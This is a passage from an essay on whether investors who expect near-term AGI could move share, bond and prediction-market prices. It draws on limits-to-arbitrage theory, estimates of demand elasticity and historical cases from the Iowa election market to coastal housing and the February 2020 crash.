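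A distant contract can also stay too expensive. A skeptic who correctly puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 5% has to put up 80 cents to bet against a contract priced at 20 cents. His expected payout is 95 cents, which is a return of only 1.7% a year unless the market pays interest on his deposit. The price of a long-dated contract can therefore be too high or too low, which makes it poor evidence of what traders believe.

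Shleifer and Vishny argued more generally in 1990 that investors with limited capital prefer to trade on pricing errors that will correct soon, because they can then use the same money again. Suppose a trader can regularly find assets that will gain 10% within a year. Ten of these trades in a row would multiply her money by 2.6, so she will buy an asset that takes ten years to correct only if it costs less than 39% of its true value. Prices that depend on distant events can therefore be much further from true value than prices that depend on next year's earnings.

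A trader can avoid the long wait by selling to somebody else who shares her forecast. James Dow and Gary Gorton showed in 1994 that such a trader relies on a chain of later buyers, each of whom must expect to find the next. Suppose she pays 20 cents for the AGI contract, has to sell in a year, and spends 1 cent on holding it. She can sell for 24 cents if she finds another believer, but for only 20 if she doesn't. She can expect a profit only if the chance of finding one is above one in four. In the last year before the deadline, she wouldn't need another buyer, because the contract would pay out. Twenty years before the deadline, her profit depends almost entirely on the chain, so traders may not act on a forecast even if they are sure it is right.

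A commenter replying to Chow and colleagues described how such a chain could break for AGI. Suppose the first believers expect about 3% of investors to join them around six years before AGI. Once everyone open to the idea has joined, opinion might not change again for years, and the latest believers would be left "holding the bag". Investors who foresee this won't join, and neither will those who expect others to foresee it. The commenter added that profits arriving just before AGI may not appeal to many people. This argument assumes a sharp divide between open-minded investors and the rest. If people differ more gradually in how much evidence they need, each new AI result should persuade a few more of them, and the chain is more likely to hold.

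Another exchange in the same comments concerned Jane Street, a large trading firm. One participant pointed out that plenty of its staff read LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AGI. Someone else replied that nobody there uses the firm's money for interest-rate bets that could last several years, because the firm doesn't make that kind of trade. An employee who wanted to make this bet would have to leave and persuade someone to provide at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

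This is one comment about one firm, and some hedge funds do make long bets on interest rates. But it is a good reason not to assume that bond prices reflect a forecast just because clever traders have read about it. An employee who did leave would be investing other people's money in a strategy that might lose for years, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

### How Michael Burry lasted long enough

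Michael Burry, a hedge fund manager in California, faced many of these problems when he bet against the US housing market, but still made a fortune. Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2010) tells Burry's story. In May 2005, Burry began buying credit default swaps on bonds backed by subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit. He paid a regular premium for each swap, as if insuring the bonds. Few investors expected the bonds to default, so the premiums were low.

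For more than a year, the fund paid premiums and collected almost nothing. It lost about 18% in 2006 while US shares rose, and many of Burry's clients, who had hired him to choose shares, wanted their money back. He put the swaps in a "side pocket", a separate account that clients cannot withdraw from until the manager sells what is in it. Some clients threatened to sue. Mortgage defaults rose sharply in 2007, the swaps soared in value, and Burry made more than $700 million for the investors who remained. He closed the fund in 2008.

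Without the side pocket, he would probably have had to sell many of the swaps shortly before they paid off. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the side pocket forced *a* down to about 1 for that part of the fund, but it lost him his clients' goodwill. Most managers would find that hard to do, and clients who have heard the story may check for a side-pocket clause before they invest.

The bet was also cheap to hold for a few years. A fund with $100 million that insures $300 million of bonds at 2% a year spends 6% of its capital annually. That adds up to 12% over two years and 60% over ten.

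Burry's success did little to correct the price. Lenders kept making subprime loans after he placed his bets, and the bonds fell heavily only when the defaults were plain to everyone. He lasted long enough to profit, which is easier than moving the price early.

He also had a fairly good idea of how long he would have to wait. Many subprime loans charged a low introductory rate for two years and then a much higher one, so he could work out when large numbers of borrowers would struggle to pay. A fund that bets on AGI has no such schedule. It may have to sell before anyone knows whether its forecast was right, as the Situational Awareness fund did in July 2026. It also can't calculate how many years of losses its clients would need to accept.

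## How much money it takes to move a market

Michael Burry's bet did little to move the mortgage market. Whether AGI believers could have more effect on share or bond prices depends on how much money they have and how readily other investors trade against them. Economists measure that readiness by the demand elasticity, the percentage by which investors cut their holdings of an asset when its price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price has to rise by 2% for investors to sell 1% of their shares.

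The price multiplier is 1 divided by the elasticity, so in this case it is 2. It gives the effect of a purchase:

percentage change in price = multiplier × purchase as a percentage of market value

An investor who spends $1 billion on shares of a company worth $100 billion buys 1% of it. With a multiplier of 2, the purchase raises the share price by 2% and the company's market value by $2 billion. The value can rise by more than the investor spent because the new price applies to every share, including those nobody traded.

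If the multiplier is close to zero, other investors will trade huge amounts near the current price, so a minority can't move it much by spending. When the multiplier is high, anyone who spends money can influence the price, whether or not they are well informed.

### Shares that join an index

When a company joins the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, funds that track the index have to buy its shares. The company's profits haven't changed, so any jump in the price should mostly reflect the buying. Vijh and Wang (2022) trace this research to Andrei Shleifer, who found in 1986 that newly added shares rose by nearly 3%. In the 1990s the average rise was 7.4%, according to *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025). If index funds had to buy 8% of a company's shares, a 7.4% rise would imply a multiplier of about 0.9.

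Over the following decades the rise shrank to less than 1%, although much more money now tracks the index. If the rise reflects the full effect of the funds' buying, the multiplier for a large company has fallen almost to zero. But traders may now guess which companies will join and buy their shares early, so that part of the rise comes before the announcement. Some companies also move up from an index of medium-sized companies, and the funds that track that index sell while the others buy. The decline is a good reason not to rely on figures from the 1990s, but it isn't enough to determine how strongly purchases move prices today.

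### Estimates from what investors own

Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo took a different approach in 2019, using records of what large institutions own. Because good news about a company raises both its share price and investors' holdings, they needed price differences that had another cause. They used the fact that many funds hold only certain shares. Suppose funds worth $500 billion can buy shares in one company and funds worth $300 billion can buy shares in a similar one. The first company's shares should cost more for a reason unrelated to its profits. Other investors' elasticity can then be estimated from how much less of the first company they hold. Chaudhry (2026), in a discussion of *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, cites Koijen and Yogo's paper among several that put the multiplier for a single company at about 2.

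The multiplier should be larger for the whole stock market. An investor who finds Ford too expensive can buy General Motors, but bonds are a poorer substitute for shares in general. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimated that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of US shares by about $5.

Their explanation is that many funds have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares. Suppose one fund owns all the shares in a small market, worth $80 million, along with $20 million of bonds, and its rules require 80% in shares. Savers move $1.25 million into it from a bond fund, of which $1 million is meant for shares. Nobody else has any shares to sell, so the fund now has $21.25 million of bonds and meets its 80% target only when its shares are worth $85 million. The $1 million meant for shares has raised their value by $5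 million, a multiplier of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

To measure the real multiplier, Gabaix and Koijen used quarterly data from 1993 to 2018 on the shares owned by households, pension funds, foreign investors and other groups. They removed changes common to all the groups, such as a reaction to economic growth, to isolate each group's own buying and selling. They then compared the largest groups' share of that trading with changes in market prices. They estimated that each dollar invested in stocks raised the market's value by $3 to $8.

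In standard economic models, buying $1 of stock raises the market's total value by 5 to 10 cents. If a government fund bought 10% of the US stock market, prices would rise by at most 1% in those models, but by 50% if each dollar raised the market's value by $5. Before releasing their paper, Gabaix and Koijen asked economists how much a $1 billion purchase would change the market's value. The median answer in both surveys was zero. The economists most often expected hedge funds and broker-dealers to trade against the buyer, but hedge funds own less than 5% of the market and sold during the 2008 financial crisis.

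### Doubts about the estimates

Hahn, He and colleagues (2026) object in *Granular Instrumental Variables* that Gabaix and Koijen's method needs many groups of investors, but the data contain only twelve. They developed a method that works with fewer. Using all twelve groups, they estimated a multiplier of 5.05 for the original period and 4.46 for 1988 to 2025, but a statistical test rejected the assumptions behind both figures. They favor the explanation that the groups' elasticities differ too much to treat as one number. With only the six largest groups, which own over 97% of the shares, the test did not reject the assumptions, and the multiplier rose to about 9. Gabaix and Koijen's method gave negative multipliers for the same six groups, which would mean that buying shares lowers their price.

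This criticism therefore raises the estimate. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) also allows investors to differ and finds an elasticity of 0.05, which implies a multiplier of 20. The direction of these results supports Gabaix and Koijen, but estimates of 5, 9 and 20 from broadly similar data suggest that nobody has measured the multiplier precisely.

Chaudhry was responding to van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), whose objection, if correct, would imply much higher elasticities. They point out that investors care about the price at which they can resell. Suppose the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promises to keep an asset's price 1% higher for a year. Once the price has jumped, the asset's return over most of that year is the same as before, so investors have no reason to sell. A researcher looking at their holdings would conclude that they ignored prices, but they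 would sell heavily as the support ended.

According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, the price differences in Koijen and Yogo's study have this problem. Shares that were expensive for the reason the study relies on did not later earn lower returns, so investors had no reason to avoid them. Without a limit that Koijen and Yogo imposed, many of their estimates imply that investors buy more of a share when its price rises.

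Chaudhry replied with the analogy of a shop that cuts the price of cereal by 10%. Customers stock up if the cut lasts one day, but buy only a little more if it is permanent. Neither response is the true elasticity, and which one is useful depends on the question. The response to a lasting price change is the relevant one for a believer who buys AI shares and keeps them until AGI arrives. Van Binsbergen and colleagues accept that permanent purchases could plausibly have a market multiplier of 2 or more.

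A purchase has its full effect on the price only if other investors expect it to last. If skeptics think margin calls will force believers to sell within a year, they can profit by selling now and buying back later, and their selling limits the price rise.

Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2026) go further in *A Trilemma for Asset Demand Estimation*, arguing that nobody can measure how demand for one asset responds to its own price without first assuming a model of how investors choose. A change in the supply of one asset also changes the prices of others that pay off in similar circumstances, and demand depends on what investors expect each asset to pay, which researchers can't observe. Two models can therefore fit the same data but imply very different elasticities.

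This is a serious objection to treating 5 as a constant, but it does less damage to the claim that large purchases move prices, which evidence from other countries also supports. Gabaix and Koijen cite studies of pension savers in Chile and of limits on new share listings in China that found multipliers between 2.2 and 6.5. The multiplier for shares as a whole is probably well above 0.1, but anyone using it should try a wide range of values.

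### Index funds and the majority

Halperin's account suggests that if some investors stop paying attention to prices, others will take the profitable trades they leave behind. *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) measures how far this happens by comparing how the same investor trades different shares, since each company has a different mix of other owners. Investors traded more aggressively when a company's other owners were less responsive to price, but this made up for only two-thirds of the lost responsiveness.

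In their model, the fraction of a small fall in active investing that passes through to the market's elasticity is

1 / (1 + χα)

where α is the fraction of investors who are active and χ measures how strongly each one reacts to the others. If nobody reacts, χ is 0 and the whole fall passes through. Haddad and colleagues estimate that χ is about 3, so if two-thirds of investors are active, one-third passes through. Active investing fell by 32% over 20 years, which made demand for individual shares about 11% less elastic. That would raise a multiplier of 1 to about 1.12.

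Index funds also reduce how much capital believers need to hold most of the actively invested money. Active investors' share of the US market fell from 78% in 2000 to 55% in 2019, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Passive Investing Spreads, Overall Market Becomes Less Competitive*. The other 45% is invested without regard to forecasts about AGI. If believers controlled 30% of all capital and invested all of it actively, they would hold about 55% of the active money.

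Shulman expected skeptics to sell as AI shares became expensive. Index funds won't, because they keep their shares as long as the companies stay in the index. Potential sellers therefore hold only part of the total value of the shares, although the measured multipliers already reflect much of this.

### What $1 trillion would do to AI shares

Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and TSMC were together worth about $19 trillion at the end of 2025. The total for AI-related shares in late 2026 depends on prices and on which other companies count, so the table assumes a round $25 trillion. Believers with $1 trillion to spend could buy 4% of these shares at current prices.

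| Multiplier | Basis | Price rise | Added market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Standard models | 0.4% | $0.1 trillion |
| 1 | Some single-company estimates | 4% | $1 trillion |
| 2 | Chaudhry's figure for single companies | 8% | $2 trillion |
| 5 | Gabaix and Koijen | 20% | $5 trillion |
| 9 | Hahn and colleagues' six largest groups | 36% | $9 trillion |

If the shares were worth half as much, the percentages would double, but the added value would stay the same.

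It isn't obvious which row applies to an industry. *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing* (Haddad, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparing similar assets measures how investors switch between them, but not how investors respond when all the prices rise together. AI companies are closer substitutes for each other than for the rest of the market, so the multiplier for the group should be higher than the single-company figure. Gabaix and Koijen cite three studies that estimate multipliers of around 5 for other groups of shares, such as those of small companies.

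Shulman is still clearly right that believers could buy only a small part of the industry, and that prices would stop well short of what believers think is right. If they thought the shares were worth three times the current price, then by the formula they would need to buy 40% of the industry, or $10 trillion, to raise the price that far with a multiplier of 5, and all of it with a multiplier of 2.

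His view that such a group could not change prices drastically is less certain. A rise of 4% or 8% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in technology shares, but a rise of 20% or 36% would be large, and believers could cause it without persuading any skeptics.

The higher figures may be too high for so large a purchase. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) describes evidence from several markets that an order's effect on price grows with the square root of its size. By that rule, if buying 1% of an industry raised its price by 5%, buying 4% would raise it by 10%, not 20%. However, this evidence is about trading orders, and in Gabaix and Koijen's model the effect of lasting flows is proportional to their size.

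The calculation also assumes that the $1 trillion moves from bonds into AI shares. Believers who already own AI shares don't push prices up further by keeping them. If believers sell other shares to buy AI shares, AI shares become more expensive relative to the rest, but the stock market as a whole needn't rise.

### What it would take to move real interest rates

The best evidence on how large trades affect government bonds comes from central banks, which bought trillions of dollars of them after the 2008 crisis. John Williams, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, summarized the US research in 2014. Most estimates implied that $600 billion of purchases lowered the ten-year interest rate by 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points.

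If sales raise rates by as much as purchases lower them, raising rates by three percentage points would take sales of 12 to 20 times $600 billion, or $7 trillion to $12 trillion. But the bond market has grown since late 2010, when $600 billion was about 6.5% of the US government debt held by the public. The equivalent sale would be between 78% and 130% of that debt, which now exceeds $30 trillion.

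By the same arithmetic, a sale of $1 trillion would raise the ten-year rate by about 0.1 percentage points if the effect depends on the size of the market, and by up to 0.4 points if it depends only on the dollar amount. Believers could use futures to sell more than they own, but even $3 trillion of sales would leave rates far below the level Chow and colleagues would expect in a market that believed in near-term AGI.

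These figures extrapolate far beyond the research, which measured changes of well under one percentage point, mostly in ordinary interest rates rather than long-term real ones. As rates rose, bonds would probably attract savers who had never considered them, and the Federal Reserve might step in. A central bank also affects prices by announcing its plans. Van Binsbergen and colleagues note that a credible promise to buy later can raise prices today without any purchase, so no single multiplier describes a central bank's purchase program. A private fund would struggle to make such a promise.

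The figures support Shulman's view that believers' money would affect AI shares before it affected interest rates. But rates could rise a lot with little trading if other bond investors also came to expect AGI.

### How much money expects AGI

Shulman's guess of less than $1 trillion dates from 2023, and there seems to be no reliable count to replace it. Records of who owns AI shares don't help much, because AGI skeptics who expect strong chip sales own them too. For the same reason, the total value of AI companies is a very poor measure of believers' capital. Cloud companies' spending on data centers is also a very poor measure, because it can pay off without AGI.

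Better evidence would come from investors who say they are betting on near-term AGI, or whose positions make little sense otherwise. The Situational Awareness fund is clearly in the first group. Founders and employees of AI laboratories may also expect AGI and have considerable wealth, but much of it is in their own companies' shares, which they would have to sell or borrow against to buy other assets.

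How much believers would spend depends on how strongly they act on their beliefs, as well as on their wealth. Gabaix and Koijen cite survey research in which changes in investors' beliefs had only a modest effect on their actions. Suppose people who together have $5 trillion come to expect AGI soon, and 30% of their money is already in AI shares. If they raise that to 50%, they buy another $1 trillion. If they raise it only to 34%, they buy $200 billion, which would lift prices by 4% with a multiplier of 5 and by less than 1% with a multiplier of 1.

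## What happened when a minority held the better forecast

Nobody knows yet who is right about AGI, and it is hard to tell whose money sets the price of a government bond. Election markets are easier to study because the operator records every trade, and after the vote everyone learns which traders had the better forecast. Forecasts about climate, population and disease are harder to trace to individual traders, but some take years to come true, as an AGI forecast might.

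### The Iowa election market of 1988

In 1988, researchers at the University of Iowa set up a market on the US presidential election between George Bush and Michael Dukakis. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) reports that 192 people from the university invested a total of $4,967. For $2.50, a trader received one share in each main candidate, including Jesse Jackson, and one share for everybody else. After the election, each share paid $2.50 multiplied by the candidate's fraction of the vote, so a Bush share priced at $1.33 implied that he would get 53.2% of the vote.

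Many traders judged events in favor of the candidate they supported. After the third debate, 80% of Dukakis's supporters thought he had done better, compared with 22% of Bush's. Supporters also tended to buy shares in their own candidate. But on the eve of the election, prices implied that Bush would lead by 8.1 percentage points of the two men's combined vote, and he won by 7.9. The final polls from six national organizations showed him leading by 4.2 to 11.6 points.

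Forsythe and colleagues credit 22 people they call marginal traders. These traders had a live offer within two cents of the day's last price, or had an offer accepted, on at least three days in the final three weeks. Their trades showed no sign of favoring their own candidate, and their median return was 9.6%, compared with zero for everyone else. They invested an average of $56 each, while the others averaged $21, and they supplied only about a quarter of the money.

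This is good evidence for Halperin's view, because the group was a minority in both numbers and capital. However, the definition picks out people whose offers were close to the market price, so it can't show that they set that price. Someone who patiently posts offers can also profit from impatient traders without having a better forecast of the election.

A simple average of biased opinions could also explain the result. Forsythe and colleagues reject this explanation because Bush's supporters held only 49.7% of the market's value by election day, less than his share of the vote. But if traders with half the money expected Bush to get 56.2% and traders with the other half expected 50.2%, the average would be exactly right. The average of the six polls was also close, at a lead of 8.5 points.

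### The trader who held up Romney's price

In 2012, a single trader kept the price of Mitt Romney's contract too high on Intrade, then a large online betting exchange. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) covers every trade in Intrade's market on that year's presidential election. The trader's account, one of 6,300, placed a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks and lost $6.9 million when Barack Obama won.

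On the afternoon of election day, this trader had open orders to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents on the dollar, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71 cents. Other traders had to buy all of those Obama contracts before the price could rise above 71 cents. As results came in, Obama's price rose on Betfair but hardly moved on Intrade. The trader spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes to keep it there. At 9 p.m. he stopped for a while, and Obama's price on Intrade quickly rose to match Betfair's.

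Filling all his orders would have taken a little over $100,000, but nobody could transfer new money to Intrade fast enough. Prices on Intrade and Betfair had also differed by 5 to 10 percentage points for months. Betting on opposite sides at the two exchanges would have guaranteed a profit before costs, as in the 2016 example of PredictIt and Betfair. But a trader would have needed a separate deposit at each exchange, Betfair charged up to 5% of winnings, and its contracts were in pounds.

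Rothschild and Sethi can't tell what the trader wanted. He may have believed Romney would win, although Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair. They find it more plausible that he hoped to encourage donors and voters, since $6.9 million is small compared with the $2.6 billion spent on the campaign.

This case supports Shulman's view that enough money can outweigh better information. Halperin's side can reply that Betfair had the better price all along and that the trader lost everything. But Intrade handled more trading on this election than any other exchange, and its price would have misled anyone who relied on it alone that evening, when accurate information mattered most.

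The other Intrade accounts also fit poorly with the idea that a few neutral experts set prices. In standard models, informed traders bet on either side depending on the news. On Intrade, 87% of traders never changed sides, and another 7% strongly favored one candidate. Traders willing to back either candidate, excluding a few who exploited price gaps, did only 15% of the trading. Rothschild and Sethi conclude that most news affected the price through trades by people who disagreed about what it meant, as in the theories of Miller and of Harrison and Kreps.

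### Betting on an election that was already over

News organizations called the 2020 presidential election for Joe Biden on November 7, but for weeks afterwards prices in some markets still implied roughly a 10% chance that Donald Trump would stay in office. Most election experts thought his chances were far lower. Shulman used this case to show how bets by partisan traders can outweigh those of informed traders.

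PredictIt's fees and betting limit kept profits small. A trader who paid 90 cents for a contract against Trump and then withdrew the $1 payout would have made about 4 cents per contract, or about $38 if she bet the maximum.

Halperin's side pointed out that government bond markets are far larger than PredictIt and have no such limits. Shulman answered that Trump's price was also too high on cryptocurrency markets, where people could bet as much as they liked. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in 2021 that he had bet about $308,000 against Trump on one of these markets and made about $57,000. He had to lock up his money for months and trust unfamiliar software, and he thought many people who could have made the same bet doubted that they knew better than the market.

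Some investors made hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. But Shulman noted that their winnings gave them only slightly more money to correct the next mistake. The price reached zero because Trump left office, so this is a poor example of informed traders correcting a market in time.

### The French trader and the 2024 election

In October 2024, a French trader known as Théo bet so heavily on Trump that many people suspected manipulation. By late that month he had bet $45 million on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency exchange without PredictIt's limits, according to a *Fortune* report cited in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). Sethi, who had studied the Romney trader, suggested that manipulation was the likely cause of Trump's high price on Polymarket, but withdrew the suggestion once Théo's identity and motive became known.

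Théo told the *Wall Street Journal* that he thought ordinary polls missed Trump voters who wouldn't admit their choice. He had paid for private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbors to vote, and the answers strongly favored Trump. By one estimate, he made about $85 million.

He seems to be a real-life example of the trader in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, who pays for research because others haven't done it. But in October, his orders looked much like those of the Romney trader twelve years earlier. Other investors had to decide how far to follow a very large buyer without knowing whether he was well informed, stubborn or trying to influence the election.

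Trump's victory is also weak evidence that Théo's forecast was better. If he helped raise the price from 50% to 60%, for example, a Trump win was only 1.2 times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one. Théo also bet that Trump would win the popular vote, which fewer people expected, so that result is somewhat stronger evidence. But the two results were closely related, and a polling error in the other direction would have made him look like the Romney trader.

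### Whose money set the price on Kalshi

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, use records from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, to ask whether traders' politics affected prices in the 2024 presidential election market. Critics had said that young men who liked Trump were pushing up the price of his contract. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male and half were under 30, but they lived mostly in places that voted for Kamala Harris. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on her.

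In Crane and Strumpf's model, the bias in a price is the difference between the traders' politics and the electorate's, multiplied by how strongly politics affects the traders' forecasts, with each trader weighted by the money at stake. Suppose the country is evenly divided, but Democrats have 70% of the money in the market and put Harris's chance of winning ten percentage points higher than Republicans do. Democrats' share of the money is 0.2 above their share of the electorate, so the price is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points too favorable to her. If the traders with most of the money ignore their own politics, there is no bias, however much their politics differ from the electorate's.

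Kalshi traders who had made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which candidate they bet on was unrelated to the politics of their neighborhoods. Crane and Strumpf call this the first direct confirmation of Forsythe and colleagues' theory in a major election market.

The result may fit Shah's account as well as Halperin's. The frequent traders were a minority of people, but they did almost all of the trading, and in Crane and Strumpf's model the price is an average of beliefs weighted by money. Volume can exaggerate a group's wealth, since a trader who buys and sells the same $1,000 of contracts fifty times adds $100,000 to the volume. Still, the Kalshi data don't show a small amount of informed capital overcoming a larger amount of uninformed capital.

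The evidence that the markets were more accurate is weaker than it looks. Crane and Strumpf use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For the national race, Kalshi and three other markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three well-known polling models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. A forecaster could have matched the markets by giving Trump about 58% every day. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so these were hardly separate tests. The most active traders had the highest returns, as one would expect of any group that leaned toward Trump in a year he won.

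Comparing markets with different amounts of money is more useful. PredictIt, with its $850 limit, scored 0.219, worse than the other markets but better than the polling models. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%, so politics considerably affected their bets. In 24 House races, where Kalshi's total volume was under $250,000, FiveThirtyEight's polling model scored 0.192 and Kalshi scored 0.241 (lower is better).

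*Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) examines which of nine betting platforms tended to change their prices first in 2024. Polymarket and Betfair together contributed nearly 85% of the information in the nine platforms' prices. Both let traders bet directly against each other instead of against a bookmaker.

### Is Polymarket's accuracy due to the crowd or a few traders?

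A study of many events can separate skill from luck better than one election can. Roberto Gomez-Cram and three colleagues examined 1.7 million Polymarket accounts, which traded $13.7 billion between 2023 and 2025. Gomez-Cram says in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of the accounts profit persistently and are mostly responsible for making prices accurate. They react to news first, and their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes. Everyone else does most of the trading without improving accuracy, and the informed traders profit from their losses.

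With so many accounts, thousands would have impressive records by luck alone. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that the researchers dealt with this by randomizing the direction of each account's bets, event by event. They counted an account as skilled if its real results were much better than those from choosing sides at random. About 3.1% of accounts, or some 54,000, passed. They separately flagged 1,950 accounts as likely insiders.

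LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44% of the skilled accounts still qualified when tested on new data. If the original results had been pure luck, only a few percent should have passed again. But more than half failed, so the informed group is probably smaller than 3%, or its members' skill doesn't last.

The skilled traders were a small minority of accounts and did less than half of the trading, yet prices still moved toward their forecasts. This is the strongest evidence for Halperin from the election and betting markets. Kyle's model also seems to describe how other traders respond. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) applied a version of Kyle's measure to 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that informed orders move prices more in markets about a single person or company than in markets on broader questions. This makes sense because a company has insiders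 who may know the answer.

Heavy trading is a poor sign of skill. Pew Research Center found that the typical Polymarket user who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks lost about $140. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1% of Polymarket wallets account for 79% of financial participation, but a wallet isn't necessarily one person, and the largest wallets may not belong to the best forecasters.

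Informed traders also have to notice a market before they can correct it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites an experiment on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, in which random trades moved prices for weeks. The effect was larger in markets with fewer traders. An analysis of Polymarket and Kalshi in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found that markets with more trading had more accurate prices, but only among those that lasted at least 90 days. One explanation in the article is that entertaining questions attract uninformed bettors first and experts arrive later.

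Most of these bets settle within months, so they can't show whether a skilled minority can also correct a price that depends on events many years away.

### Weather futures and climate models

Weather futures are bets on temperature, and energy companies use them to insure against mild winters or cool summers. A common type pays $20 for each heating degree day in a month. Each degree that a day's average temperature falls below 65°F counts as one degree day, so a day averaging 40°F counts as 25. If climate change makes January one degree warmer, a typical contract for a cold city loses 31 degree days, or $620. A trader who ignored the warming would keep overpaying by that amount.

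In 2021, Wolfram Schlenker and Charles Taylor published a test of these prices for eight US cities from 2001 to 2020. The prices followed a warming trend much like the one in climate models. Traders could have produced this trend from recent temperatures alone, without trusting any model. But where the models and local temperature records disagreed about how fast a city or month was warming, prices matched the models better. The exception was February in the Northeast, where prices implied cooling. Newer research had linked cold spells there to a weakening of the polar vortex, the winds that usually hold cold air near the Arctic, and the older climate models didn't include this effect.

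Millions of Americans doubted climate change throughout this period, with no visible effect on the price of weather futures. This fits Halperin's remark that market prices are not a democracy. It is weaker evidence about Shah's argument, because there is no sign that the doubters had much money in this market. A trader could also succeed without believing a forecast for 2050, by predicting the coming winter slightly better than somebody using old averages, and she found out within months whether she had.

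### Coastal houses and local opinion

Coastal house prices depend on the same science, but the flooding may be decades away. In 2020, Markus Baldauf, Lorenzo Garlappi and Constantine Yannelis studied sales of houses that rising seas are projected to flood, comparing areas with different opinions about climate change. These houses sold for about 7% less where the proportion of believers was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas.

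The flood projections are public and don't depend on who lives nearby, so a market that fully reflected them shouldn't produce this pattern. The areas may differ in other ways, such as income or spending on sea walls, although the researchers tried to account for these. A study published the same year by Justin Murfin and Matthew Spiegel found little sign that sea-level projections affect house prices at all. Whichever study is right, house prices follow climate science less closely than weather futures do.

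Laura Bakkensen and Lint Barrage surveyed Rhode Island residents door to door to learn who buys these houses. They found that many residents underestimated their flood risk. About 40% of those in high-risk areas said they weren't at all worried about a flood in the next ten years. People who worried less were more likely to live by the sea. Using the survey in a model of the housing market, Bakkensen and Barrage estimated in 2022 that coastal houses cost 6% to 13% more than they were worth.

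That figure depends on their model, because nobody can observe the true value of a house. But Miller's theory predicts this kind of mispricing, since people who worry about flooding, like the fund managers in Boomville, can't sell the houses short.

### Profits that depend on children already born

A baby boom should raise demand for bicycles several years later, for beer after about two decades, and for nursing homes much later. Birth counts are public, and hardly anyone disputes them. In 2007, Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet used these predictable shifts in demand to test how far ahead investors look.

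"Demographics and Industry Returns" forecast demand in each industry from the ages of the population and what people of each age usually buy. Demand growth expected within the next five years or so didn't predict share returns, which suggests that prices already reflected it. But an extra percentage point of yearly growth expected five to ten years ahead predicted returns 5 to 10 percentage points higher over the next year. A strategy that used these forecasts would have earned about 6% a year after adjusting for risk.

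DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that investors pay little attention to anything more than about five years away. Suppose a share pays $5 a year, investors want a return of 8%, and demographic change will raise the payment to $6 after ten years. The share is worth about $68.30, but investors who ignore the change will pay only $62.50. Five years later, investors start to account for the change and the price jumps to $71, a rise of almost 14%.

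An investor who notices the mistake at the start would also gain that 14%, but spread over five years it adds only about 2.6% a year to her normal return. As Shleifer and Vishny argued, she would do better to trade on mistakes that other investors will correct sooner.

The evidence comes from a limited number of industries, and the pattern in past returns could be a coincidence. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for Chow and colleagues' argument. Prices seem not to have reflected public facts about profits more than five years away, even though nobody had to overcome a skeptical majority and shares in many of these industries were fairly easy to buy or short.

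### Cancer news that investors had already seen

EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, had rights to a treatment that had shrunk tumors in mice. Its shares closed at about $12 on Friday, May 1, 1998. That Sunday, the *New York Times* described the treatment on its front page. The shares opened at $85 on Monday and closed at about $52. Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev pointed out in 2001 that the main facts had appeared more than five months earlier in the scientific journal *Nature* and on an inside page of the *Times*. The shares rose about 28% after those earlier reports.

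Unlike the earlier reports, the front-page article included enthusiastic comments from famous scientists, and its position showed that the newspaper's editors considered the story important. It is hard to believe that this made the company four times as valuable. The more natural explanation for the price rise is that thousands of people who had never heard of EntreMed read the front page.

This is strong evidence that publishing a fact doesn't guarantee that a price reflects it, but weaker evidence that a better-informed minority was right. In November 1998, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that other laboratories couldn't reproduce the results, and the shares fell by about a quarter in a day, to roughly $25. The treatment never became the hoped-for cure. The investors who read *Nature* and valued the company at $12 to $15 may have had the better forecast, but those who rushed in that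 May kept the price above that range for months.

### The weeks before shares fell in February 2020

China locked down Wuhan on January 23, 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 still reached a record high on February 19. It fell more than 3% on February 24 and was down 34% from its peak by March 23.

On one reading, investors were slow to accept a forecast that a minority had already made. By early February, some epidemiologists and amateur forecasters were warning that people could spread the virus before they felt ill, which would make it very hard to contain. These warnings were public, and anyone with a brokerage account could have bet against the index. Most investors may have been waiting for others to take the threat seriously.

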